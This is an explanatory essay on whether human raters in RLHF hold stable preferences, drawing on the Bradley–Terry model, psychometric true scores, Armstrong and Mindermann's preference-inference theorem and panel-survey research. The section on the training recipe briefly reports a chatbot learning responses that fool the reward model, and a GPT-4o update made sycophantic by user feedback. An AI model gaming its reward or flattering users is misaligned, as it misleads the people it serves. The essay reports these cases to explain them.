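# Do human raters have a stable preference for AI training to recover?

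## How ratings train AI, and two views of what a rating reports

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Its best-known use is in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rater reads two answers to the same question and says which is better, or reads one answer and gives it a score. Each recorded judgement is called a label. Developers collect many labels, train a second model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as currently the dominant technique for fitting language models to human goals and values.

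Training on labels usually assumes that the rater already prefers one of the answers and that the label shows which one, with some error. But psychologists and survey researchers have doubted for about sixty years that people have a preference on every question they are asked. If they are right about the questions raters get, some of the preferences developers train on didn't exist until someone asked.

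### From labels to a chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it is not much use for conversation. Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and, within a few lines, an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training that includes RLHF, replies that Bush was president and served two terms, then stops.

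The standard recipe for the further training has three stages, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out:

1. Developers fine-tune the raw model on good examples of instructions and responses, so that it answers questions at all.
2. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, raters rank or compare them, and developers train a reward model to predict which response the raters prefer.
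3. The chatbot writes fresh responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The last stage usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This is because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a chatbot trained against it for long enough can learn to give responses that get high scores from the reward model but would not get them from the raters. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, and people preferred the resulting models to much larger ones without the extra training.

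During the last stage, the reward model scores responses that no person has seen, by extrapolating from the ones that people compared. Any quirk in the original labels can therefore spread well beyond the pairs that the raters looked at. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. The question about labels remains, because these methods use the same comparisons.

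### The formula in the middle

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. Raters mostly supply comparisons, though, and to get from comparisons to numbers developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

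Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. The two responses have latent scores r(A) and r(B), meaning that nobody observes them. The rest of the expression is the logistic function, which turns any gap between the two scores into a probability. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 75% when A's score is about 1.1 higher, and about 95% when it is 3 higher.

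Training fits the reward model's scores to the labels. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. This penalty is 0.69 if the two responses had equal scores, 0.29 if the chosen response scored 1.1 higher, and 1.39 if it scored 1.1 lower. The training program makes small adjustments to the reward model to reduce the average penalty. If the same pair comes up many times and raters choose A in three cases out of four, the average penalty is lowest when A scores 1.1 higher than B, because that gap corresponds to a 75% chance that a rater chooses A.

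This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that shifting the scores of all the responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Labels of this kind therefore can't show how good a response is in absolute terms. In practice, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, the chosen response is only better than the one the rater saw beside it, and both may be wrong.

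The formula allows for error, since a rater who scores A higher will still sometimes pick B, but it has no term for a rater who has no scores for A or B.

### Where human labels still come in

"Elicitation" is the whole procedure that produces a label, including the question, instructions, interface, order and setting. These procedures differ a good deal. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, allows ties. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers who collect graded ratings mostly reduce them to a chosen response and a rejected one before training. Many raters are professionals who follow long written instructions, and Lambert estimates that a small contract for their labels costs around $500,000.

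RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and coding, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for being right. Lambert tells his students in *Lecture 8* that preferences are what developers "reach for when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF labels often fail to reflect genuine preferences, but they still regard preference labels as central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

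Recent cases partly support them. In May 2025, OpenAI said that an April update to GPT-4o had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal, which it thought might have helped make the model sycophantic. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared long research reports in pairs. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority vote became the training label. Human raters also evaluate models. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared a model's responses to 150 prompts before and after training, without knowing which was which. Arena sells companies evaluations based on such comparisons, and in 2026 its annualized revenue reached about $100 million.

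Other developers collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model. Many developers also use AI judges in place of people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", but such data can come from people or AI judges, and Lambert says the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. So it's hard to say how much today's leading systems depend on new human labels. These labels clearly matter in evaluation and in the kinds of training where nobody can write down a correct answer.

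### The two views

On the fixed-preference view, a label is a noisy reading of a preference that the rater already has. Her tastes and values already settle which of two responses she would prefer after reading them, even if she has never seen either one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the assumption in full: each person has a preference for every possible prompt and pair of responses, including those she will never see. The label then depends on unobservable rewards "assigned internally by the individual". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise describes developers as inferring a latent reward function from noisy human preferences. If this view is right, developers can improve their data by collecting more labels, or more careful ones, and the errors will tend to cancel out.

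The no-fact view is that, for many questions, nothing about the rater determines her answer before she gives it. The label correctly records what she said, but she had no earlier ranking for it to match or miss.

Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of two decades of psychological experiments, is a standard statement of this second position. Slovic borrows a story from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." For the first umpire, a value is like body temperature, which exists and which people read with some error. This is roughly the Bradley–Terry picture. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the last umpire best, and that in hard or unfamiliar decisions people build a preference on the spot instead of reading it off a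 "master list". If he's right about some of the questions that raters face, developers who want to recover the rater's preference on those questions first have to say what they are trying to recover.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that raters lack stable preferences may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the rater has no opinion. A rater who has to score a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" out of 100 will find hardly anything to like or dislike, and puts down a number because the form requires one. An answer like this, from someone who has no preference before or after giving it, is usually called a non-attitude.

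They may instead mean that the rater forms an opinion when asked. This is a constructed preference, and it can be sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and they suggest that the score depended on which impression the rater had at the time. Such a label still carries information about which consideration was foremost in the rater's mind.

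Or they may mean that the rater has a stable disposition to answer differently in different settings. Suppose she wants brevity in a summary and doesn't mind length in a short story. Her choices between long and short texts will look inconsistent to anyone who ignores the task, but she would explain them the same way whenever she was asked. Her preference exists before anyone asks, but it depends on the setting, so a single score for each response can't express it, though a score that also depended on the setting could.

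A stable disposition of this sort is therefore compatible with the fixed-preference view, but a missing opinion or one formed on the spot is not. In a dataset, all three can appear as one person giving different answers to what looks like the same question. Telling them apart takes deliberate tests, such as repeating items or changing the wording and the setting.

Each view may also be right about different questions, and both can be partly right about the same one. A preference can be firm or weak, and a rater may have a partial opinion that they complete only when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues think the standard picture is a reasonable approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold steady attitudes about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those attitudes. Slovic applies his view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar,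 which excludes many ordinary choices. Developers should worry about where his view applies, because they rely on preference labels most where there is no right answer to check, and a fair number of those questions are complex or unfamiliar to the rater.

### Three times in four

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the question "Should voting be compulsory?" The neutral reply sets out the main arguments on each side without picking a side. The committed reply answers yes and gives reasons. She makes this comparison many times, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her last answer, and she picks the neutral reply three times out of four.

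On the fixed-preference view, she slightly prefers the neutral reply. Its Bradley–Terry score is about 1.1 higher, and the times she chose the committed reply are noise. On the no-fact view, she has no ranking of the two. The neutral reply seemed fair to her on some days and evasive on others, and 75% is how often it happened to seem fair under the conditions in which she saw it.

The same rater might instead compare Llama's rambling answer about the president in 2006, including the plant convention, with Tülu's two clear sentences. She will pick Tülu's answer almost every time, and so will nearly everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt a great many labels, but they accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality, like this one, probably reflect stable preferences. If she does once choose the rambling answer, the natural explanation on either view is that she clicked the wrong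 button.

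## What repeated choices can and cannot prove

A rater who picks the neutral reply about compulsory voting three times out of four may have a mild preference and sometimes choose against it by mistake, or she may have no ranking and answer based on whatever comes to mind. Repeating the question helps distinguish these possibilities less than one might expect, and the reason goes back to how psychologists learned to handle scores that change from one occasion to the next.

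### True scores

In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the average mark from competent critics is an essay's true mark, and that each critic's departure from the average is an error. Psychologists turned this into the standard model of mental testing:

answer = true score + error

Edgeworth took the idea from physics and astronomy. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different readings and averages them. The planet has a position whether or not anyone measures it, and the astronomer assumes that the readings scatter evenly around it. If the telescope is misaligned, that assumption is false, and the average will be wrong however many readings go into it.

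Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick wrote the classic statement of the model in their 1968 textbook. They couldn't make the same assumption about people, who remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired, so they relied on a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again, many times. Mr. Brown isn't sure how he feels, so his answers vary, and the proportion of favourable answers is his true score. Lord and Novick define the true score as the average over such repetitions, and the error as the difference between an answer and that average. The errors therefore average out to zero by definition, however Mr. Brown answers.

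The psychometrician Denny Borsboom later pointed out that every procedure gives every person a true score. He imagines a test that asks people whether they would like to be military leaders, whether they are over six feet tall, and what a simple sum comes to, then multiplies the total by the number of letters in their name. The scores would probably be very reliable, but they would measure nothing of interest. A rater who decides by tossing a coin also has a true score, which is 0.5 if the neutral reply counts as 1 and the committed reply as 0. The rater in the example has a true score of 0.75, but having a true score is no evidence that she had a preference before anyone asked.

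Even when there is a fact to measure, the true score can differ from it. Suppose a medical test detects a disease in 80% of the people who have it. A patient with the disease should get a 1, but her true score on the test is 0.8. Similarly, a rater who definitely prefers the neutral reply but misreads the screen a quarter of the time has a true score of 0.75.

The definition also leaves open what may change between repetitions. If everything stays the same, including her mood and what she had been reading, perhaps she would always give the same answer and there would be no error. If anything may change, the repetitions include conditions in which no rater would ever work. Somebody has to decide which changes count as error. *A causal theory of error scores* (2024) points out that many assumptions in psychological testing are assumptions about error, and that researchers typically don't say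 how they interpret error. A developer who averages a rater's labels across her good and bad days has decided that her mood is error. On the no-fact view, her mood may help produce an answer in the first place.

### Asking twice

The Bradley–Terry model assigns a score gap to any pair of responses in much the same way. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over the other, so the rater's odds of 3 to 1 give a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Choosing one response 60% of the time gives a gap of 0.41, and choosing it 90% of the time gives 2.20. Every rate between 0% and 100% corresponds to some gap, so labels on a single pair can't contradict the model.

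Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that developers can recover the gap from choice rates if three conditions hold. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that pair. Nothing unobserved may influence both which texts people see and which they prefer. Every combination of texts must have some chance of coming up. They worry most about hidden influences, which can easily arise when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics and also like technical answers, so a reward model trained mostly on their choices may learn that technical answers are good. But the proof assumes that each person already has an answer for every pair, so it can't show that the rater had one.

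Now suppose the rater labels the two replies about voting twice, with nothing carried over from one occasion to the other. She picks the neutral reply both times with probability 0.75², and the committed reply both times with probability 0.25². Her chance of agreeing with herself is therefore

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

This figure is the same on both views because it depends only on the 75% and the independence of the two occasions. A hundred repetitions would give a better estimate of the 75% but still wouldn't show where it comes from.

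Repetition does settle something else, which is whether raters disagree with themselves or with each other. Many datasets contain only one label per rater for each pair, and each of these three groups would then produce the same 75%:

| Group of raters | Choices of the neutral reply | Average self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks it three times in four | 75% | 62.5% |
| Half always pick it, half pick it every other time on average | 75% | 75% |
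| Three-quarters always pick it, one-quarter never do | 75% | 100% |

In general, average self-agreement is 0.625 plus twice the variance of the raters' individual choice rates. The last group seems to support the fixed-preference view, since everyone in it has a definite answer, though the answers differ. But a rater who remembers her last answer, or who always clicks on the longer text, will also agree with herself. The group where everyone wavers is consistent with both views.

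Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish two ways of wavering. With response noise, a person has fixed values but answers noisily, most of all when the options are close. With preference noise, the values themselves are drawn afresh each time from a range of possibilities. The paper's examples are moral choices, such as whether a kidney should go to a patient who has waited five years and has three elderly dependants, or to one who has waited one year, has no dependants and works longer hours.

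The researchers simulated raters with response noise and raters with preference noise to test active learning, a method that picks each new question based on the answers so far. The best version they tried learned faster than random questioning under response noise, but under preference noise it did so only when the noise was small. No people took part, so the simulations can't show which kind of noise real raters have. They show that a developer who mistakes one kind for the other may choose the wrong method. They also suggest a way to distinguish the two, since a rater whose values shift from day to day should change answers to several related questions at once, whereas misclicks on different questions should be unrelated.

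### Changing what shouldn't matter

Changing something that should be irrelevant is a better test than repeating the question. Suppose the prompt becomes "Should everyone have to vote?" and the two replies stay the same. On the fixed-preference view, she still likes the neutral reply slightly more. The new wording might confuse her, which would push her choices towards 50%, because a score gap reflects both how much she prefers a response and how consistently she acts on that preference. But confusion alone can't make her pick the neutral reply less than half the time. If she now picks it only 40% of the time, something other than random error has changed her answer. The no-fact view can explain this, because the new wording may make her think of evasiveness more often.

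Researchers can also swap the sides of the screen on which the two replies appear. Suppose a rater picks the neutral reply 86% of the time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The odds are about 6 and 1.5, which fit a preference that gives the neutral reply odds of 3 and a left-hand position that doubles the odds of whichever reply is there. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar allow for this kind of position effect, which is compatible with a fixed preference as long as it's similar from pair to pair. If a rater instead picks the neutral reply 75% of the time on the left and 25% on the right, her choices show a liking for the left and no preference between the replies. Had the neutral reply always been on the left, a reward model would still have learned a gap of 1.10 from her labels.

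The Bradley–Terry model also makes a prediction about three responses, because score gaps add up. Call the neutral reply A, the committed reply B, and a "yes" with no reasons C. If a rater's odds of picking A over B are 3 to 1 and her odds of picking B over C are 2 to 1, the score gaps are ln 3 and ln 2. The gap between A and C must then be ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6, so she should pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

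If each comparison brings different considerations to mind, nothing guarantees this. A and B might make her think about balance, B and C about effort, and A and C about getting a straight answer. She could even choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each three times in four. From the first two rates, the model would predict that she chooses A over C 90% of the time, but she would do so only 25% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three.

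A rater with stable preferences can still fail the product rule, so a failure is weaker evidence of instability than it seems. Suppose C is a copy of B with one spelling mistake. When she sees them side by side, she spots the mistake and picks B 95% of the time, for odds of 19. If she picks A over B with odds of 3, the rule predicts odds of 57 for A over C. But a spelling mistake wouldn't make her nearly certain in a choice between a neutral and a committed reply. The prediction is wrong because the model treats the odds of 19 as a large difference in value, when they only reflect an easy comparison.

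Pooling raters can also break the rule, even if every rater has a fixed ranking and never makes an error. If three-quarters of them rank A over B and two-thirds rank B over C, the share who pick A over C can be anything from 42% to 100%, depending on how the rankings overlap. The test therefore has to use one person, or people who are very alike, and one person won't give a hundred independent answers to the same question.

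Passing the test doesn't prove the fixed-preference view either. Suppose a rater simply picks whichever reply on the screen catches her attention first. If the chances of A, B and C doing so are in the proportions 6 to 2 to 1, her odds will be 3 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 6 for A over C, exactly as the rule requires, although she had no ranking before she looked. A defender of fixed preferences might reply that 6, 2 and 1 are just her preference scores. That reply seems fair if the proportions also stay the same after rewording and swapping sides. A reward model would then have something stable to learn, and developers could reasonably leave open whether to call it a preference.

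### The bias term that explains everything

Suppose a rater chooses the neutral reply 75% of the time, then 40% of the time after a change of wording. A defender of the fixed-preference view can easily explain the drop by saying that her preference for the neutral reply is still 1.10 in log-odds, and that the new wording adds a bias of 1.50 against it. With the bias included, the model fits perfectly.

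The opposite explanation predicts the same choices. Perhaps the new wording shows her real preference, which is 0.41 in favour of the committed reply, and the old wording had a bias of 1.50 towards the neutral one. To determine which reply she prefers, we would need to know which wording is unbiased, and we can't learn that from her choices.

The defender can make a stronger case by limiting how the bias can vary. Suppose a rater repeatedly judges 20 pairs, each in both left-right orders. That gives 40 choice rates, and a model with 20 score gaps and one shared bonus for the left-hand option has only 21 adjustable numbers to fit them. This model could easily fail, so a good fit would be some evidence for it. A model with a separate bias for every pair and every setting can fit any set of choice rates, so its fit is not evidence that it is right.

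Swapping sides also has an advantage that rewording lacks, because the two layouts mirror each other. It is natural to assume that the left-hand position helps an option in one layout as much as it hurts it in the other, so averaging the two results gives the preference. Two wordings of a question about voting have no obvious midpoint. A developer can average over several wordings, but the result depends on which wordings are chosen, and an equally sensible set might give a different average or even a different winner.

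### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The problem with the bias term is a small case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a program designed to infer a person's preferences from their behavior. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the program already has a record of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing.

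They then model the person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The pair explains the person's behaviour, π, if p(R) = π.

It can be proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that always produces the person's actual behaviour, regardless of the reward function. This planner is compatible with every reward function, including one according to which the person is wrong about everything.

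Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations is not enough to determine what the rater values, although they agree that simplicity usually settles problems of this kind. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. Any explanation of the rater's labels has to include enough information to reproduce them, and several silly ones require almost nothing more. In one, she values nothing and just clicks the way she clicks. In another, she values exactly the clicks she makes and carries out her wishes perfectly. In a third, she values the opposite of every click and gets it wrong every time.

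Sensible explanations are probably longer, because they have to describe people's biases in detail. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that sensible explanations are longer, and they call this claim a conjecture. The rest of the argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a sufficiently strange one could make any explanation short.

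They also make a neater argument that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse all the values in any explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means multiplying every score by −1 and assuming that raters tend to pick the response with the lower score, which leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The usual model therefore assumes that raters are more likely to choose what they value more, and no number of labels could confirm that assumption.

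Which explanation is right matters because developers act on the values as well as the predictions. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity requires. An engineer could use either theory because their predictions never differ. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still require opposite actions from an AI system that tries to satisfy those preferences. In the comments, one reader imagines an AI that concludes that people want heroin, because those who try it want more, and that everyone who has never tried it is making a mistake.

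The explanation on which the rater values nothing is an extreme form of the no-fact view, so her choices alone can neither refute that view nor establish it. The theorem isn't a special reason to doubt raters, though, because it applies equally to a man running out of a burning house. His running would also fit a desire to be burned, if he were very bad at getting what he wants. We rightly don't take that possibility seriously, but the theorem shows that we rely on assumptions about how wants lead to actions, and that we didn't get those assumptions from watching him run.

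Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. The most familiar is that people choose what they value, apart from random error, but the authors consider this too strong because human errors are often systematic. A weaker assumption is that people's planning is close to this ideal and departs from it in ways that a program can learn from data. People also agree fairly well about which behaviour is irrational, and a program could start from those shared judgements. For raters, a modest normative assumption would be that a preference between two replies shouldn't depend on which side of the screen each appears on. Anyone who accepts this can treat a position effect as error, which makes the tests described earlier informative again.

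Another approach is to look at how the person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and she calls his bet. She might want his money, or she might want to lose to him because she hopes to seduce him, and his confident play has convinced her that he'll win. She would call in either case. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. But the observer would have to know what each part of her reasoning represents, which is hard to work out in a computer program and harder in a brain. Asking a rater for her reasons is easier, but her explanation is more behaviour to interpret, and she may have constructed it on the spot too.

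### Preferences with gaps

So far we have assumed that a rater either has a score for each reply or has no preferences at all. Philosophers and economists also discuss preferences that are real but incomplete. If a person's preferences are complete, then for any two options they prefer one, prefer the other, or are indifferent. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs for which none of these is true.

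Gaps of this kind are easy to confuse with a milder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some philosophers call two things incommensurable when one is better but nobody can put a number on how much better, as oatmeal might be clearly better than cereal for breakfast. Other philosophers reserve the word for cases in which no ranking is possible. A rater who can't say how much better one response is can still give good comparisons. If she has no ranking of the two responses at all, her label doesn't reflect a preference between them.

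The small-improvement test is meant to distinguish a gap in a person's preferences from indifference. In Ruth Chang's example, a person is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better than the other. If the legal salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is plainly better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than philosophy. Had the two careers been equal, any improvement to one should have made that one better, just as a person who doesn't care which of two identical banknotes she gets will take the one that comes with a free coffee. So the careers were not equal, and since neither was better, the person had no complete ranking of them.

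The same test works for the replies about voting. A rater might be unable to choose between the neutral reply and the committed one. If she prefers the neutral reply with a helpful example added, but still can't choose between that improved version and the committed reply, she wasn't merely indifferent between the original two.

This is close to the product rule with one pair tied. Suppose she picks the neutral and committed replies equally often, for odds of 1, and picks the improved neutral reply over the original with odds of 9. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts odds of 9 for the improved version over the committed reply. If she instead picks the improved version over the committed reply near 50% of the time, no set of scores fits her choices. But the spelling-mistake problem applies here too, because an improvement can be obvious beside the original and matter little beside something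 quite different. The argument works best when people report their attitudes directly, and choice rates are a poor substitute for those reports.

Philosophers dispute the conclusion even for direct reports. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the test can't separate a real gap from vagueness. It may be unclear which career is better, just as it can be unclear whether a man is tall, but that is different from there being no ranking. Chang herself thinks such options can be compared by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which standards of rationality a person has to meet for the test to reveal incompleteness. They add that a person with such a gap can still choose rationally.

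These disputes matter less to someone collecting labels than they do in philosophy. If a real gap and a vague ranking both leave the comparison unsettled, the rater has no definite answer to give, although her views on other comparisons may be very stable. She may be sure that the improved neutral reply beats the original and have no preference between either of them and the committed one. An interface that makes her choose will record a winner anyway. A "tie" button helps somewhat, but it records indifference and a gap in the same way. To separate them, a developer would have to follow each tie with a slightly better version of one reply, check that the rater prefers it to the original, and see whether she still presses "tie" when comparing it against the other reply.

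## Panel surveys: sixty years of dispute over unstable opinions

An interface without a "tie" button makes a rater choose even if she has no view, and a pollster can do the same to a voter. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what such answers mean. Much of their evidence comes from panel surveys, in which interviewers ask the same people the same questions months or years apart.

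### Converse and the coin-tossers

The political scientist Philip Converse started the dispute in 1964 with an essay on the belief systems of ordinary citizens. He used a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, with questions on policies such as foreign aid, school desegregation and guaranteed jobs. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Their party loyalties were far more stable. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to the same side, but he had no repeated interviews with them.

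Converse found that voters' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If the voters had simply changed their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because there was less time for change between 1958 and 1960.

Converse concluded that some voters had a firm opinion and kept it, while the rest had no opinion and answered more or less at random. If 30 people in 100 have fixed opinions, evenly divided between the two sides, and the other 70 toss a coin at each interview, about half of the coin-tossers will repeat their first answer by chance. About 65 people in 100 then stay on the same side, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. The correlation between any two interviews is 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that everyone repeats their answer and 0 means that one answer does not help predict the other.

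This model also predicts how answers at the second and third interviews should correlate. The 35 people who switched sides between the first two interviews are all coin-tossers, so their second and third answers should be uncorrelated. The 65 who stayed on the same side include the 30 with fixed opinions, so the correlation across all 65 should be 30/65, or 0.46.

Converse ran this test on a question about whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. He calculated that the two correlations should be 0 and 0.47, and they turned out to be 0.004 and 0.49. He had picked this question because it seemed most likely to fit, since it was remote from most people's lives and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. Other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their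 opinions.

He estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on power and housing. The other answers are usually called "non-attitudes", after a paper he wrote in 1963, *Attitudes and Non-Attitudes*.

### Achen's correction

If Converse was right, polls were reporting opinions that many people didn't hold. Achen (1975) reanalyzed the panel and argued that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions and answer categories. On this account, which applies the true-score model of mental testing to politics, voters have stable attitudes. But a voter who moderately supports foreign aid may not know whether that counts as agreeing that the country should help "poorer countries", and may answer differently each time.

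Two interviews can't show whether a low correlation comes from changing attitudes or from error, but three can if certain assumptions hold. In the simplest version of the calculation, a share q of the variation in people's answers comes from their true attitudes and the rest is random error. Call q the reliability of the question. Let s be the correlation between true attitudes in 1956 and 1958, and t the correlation between true attitudes in 1958 and 1960. The correlations between the answers are then:

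- 1956 and 1958: q × s
- 1958 and 1960: q × t
- 1956 and 1960: q × s × t

Error lowers all three correlations by the same factor, q, but the four-year correlation also reflects real change over both two-year periods. Multiplying the two-year correlations and dividing by the four-year one gives q. If the answers correlate at 0.40 over each two-year period and 0.32 over all four years, q is 0.50, and s and t are both 0.80. If all three correlations are 0.30, q is 0.30 and the true attitudes are perfectly stable. Converse's evidence that 1956 answers predicted 1960 answers as well as 1958 answers did therefore supports Achen's argument.

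The calculation assumes that a person's errors in one year are unrelated to their errors in another year and to their true attitude. Someone who always agrees with every statement the interviewer reads out breaks this assumption, because their habit looks like a stable attitude. The calculation also assumes that reliability is the same each year, and that the 1956 attitude affects the 1960 attitude only through the 1958 one.

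Even if all these assumptions hold, a "stable true attitude" may not reflect an actual opinion. In the imaginary electorate with 70 coin-tossers, all three correlations are 0.30, so a researcher using this method would conclude that true attitudes never changed, even though 70 people in 100 had no opinion. Like the coin-tossing rater, each of them has a true score that stays halfway between the two sides.

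### Why three interviews aren't enough

Converse's test has a similar weakness. Imagine another electorate, in which everyone leans one way or the other. Half lean towards each side, and each person takes the side they favour 77% of the time. Nobody has a fixed answer and nobody tosses a coin, yet the first three interviews look just like those from Converse's electorate:

| | 30 in 100 fixed, 70 toss coins | Everyone takes their favoured side 77% of the time |
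|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Correlation between the second and third, among people who had switched | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between the second and third, among people who had stayed | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Same side in three interviews | 48% | 48% |
| Same side in ten interviews | 30% | 8% |

The zero is surprising because the people who switched in the second electorate do have leanings. But someone who went from "yes" to "no" has given one answer of each kind, and so has someone who went from "no" to "yes", so neither is more likely than the other to say "yes" next time. The two electorates start to differ only at the fourth interview, and the difference is easy to see by the tenth.

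Converse knew that other models could fit his data. He considered one in which the people who seemed to answer at random understood the question but were evenly torn between the two sides. He thought this was absurd because the question would have to leave some people certain, everyone else evenly torn, and nobody in between. He added that people with intermediate leanings weren't needed to explain the answers. They may not be, but the table shows that his test can't rule them out when opinion divides evenly between two sides.

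Converse had better evidence from people who had brought up a subject in the interviews without prompting. Their answers on that subject were much more stable, approaching the stability of party loyalties. If vague wording were the only cause of instability, these people's answers should have been unstable too. Achen's defenders could reply that people who care about a subject also find questions about it easier to interpret.

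*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that early research didn't find more stable answers among politically aware people, but that studies published in 1989 and 1990, which measured awareness with tests of political knowledge, did. So the amount of error seems to depend on who is answering as well as on the question, which makes it harder to attribute all of it to the wording.

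Wording and format still matter. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, a newer study, reports that 5-point scales generally work better than 11-point ones. On average, it attributes 76% of the variation in answers to what the questions were meant to measure and 23% to random error, whereas Zaller and Feldman had put the error in typical questions at half or more. The newer figure is encouraging for people who write surveys, but an answer without random error can still be one that the voter worked out during the interview.

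### Averaging many questions

In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder made a new case that most people have stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy. They averaged each person's answers to many questions in the same area, so that the errors on different questions would partly cancel out.

Averaging answers can cancel out opinions on individual questions along with the error, so a stable average does not show that people have a stable opinion on each question. Suppose the answers to one question have 100 units of variation, with 20 from a broad leaning, such as a general dislike of government spending, 20 from stable opinions about that question alone, and 60 from error. Asking the question twice would give a correlation of 0.40. In the average of 20 such questions, the leaning still contributes 20 units, but the separate opinions contribute only 1 and the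 errors 3. Asking all 20 questions twice would therefore give a correlation of 21/24, or about 0.88, between the two averages.

Now suppose that nobody has a separate opinion on any of the questions, and error makes up the other 80%. The correlation for a single question falls to 0.20, but that for the average falls only to about 0.83 (20/24). The average is nearly as stable as before because averaging had already removed almost all of the separate opinions along with the errors. A stable average is therefore good evidence that people have a broad leaning, but hardly any evidence that they have an opinion on each question.

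Sometimes a voter's existing leanings seem to settle her opinion of a new policy. If she opposes nearly all government spending, she will oppose a new housing programme the first time she hears of it. But if she wants the government to help the poor and also distrusts big government, her leanings conflict, and both may be very stable without settling what she thinks of the programme.

### Answers from a mix of considerations

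Zaller and Feldman think that most people have reasons to favour each side of most political issues. They call these reasons "considerations". When an interviewer asks a question, a person averages whichever considerations come to mind, and is more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. If the question is hurried and the subject unfamiliar, only one may come to mind.

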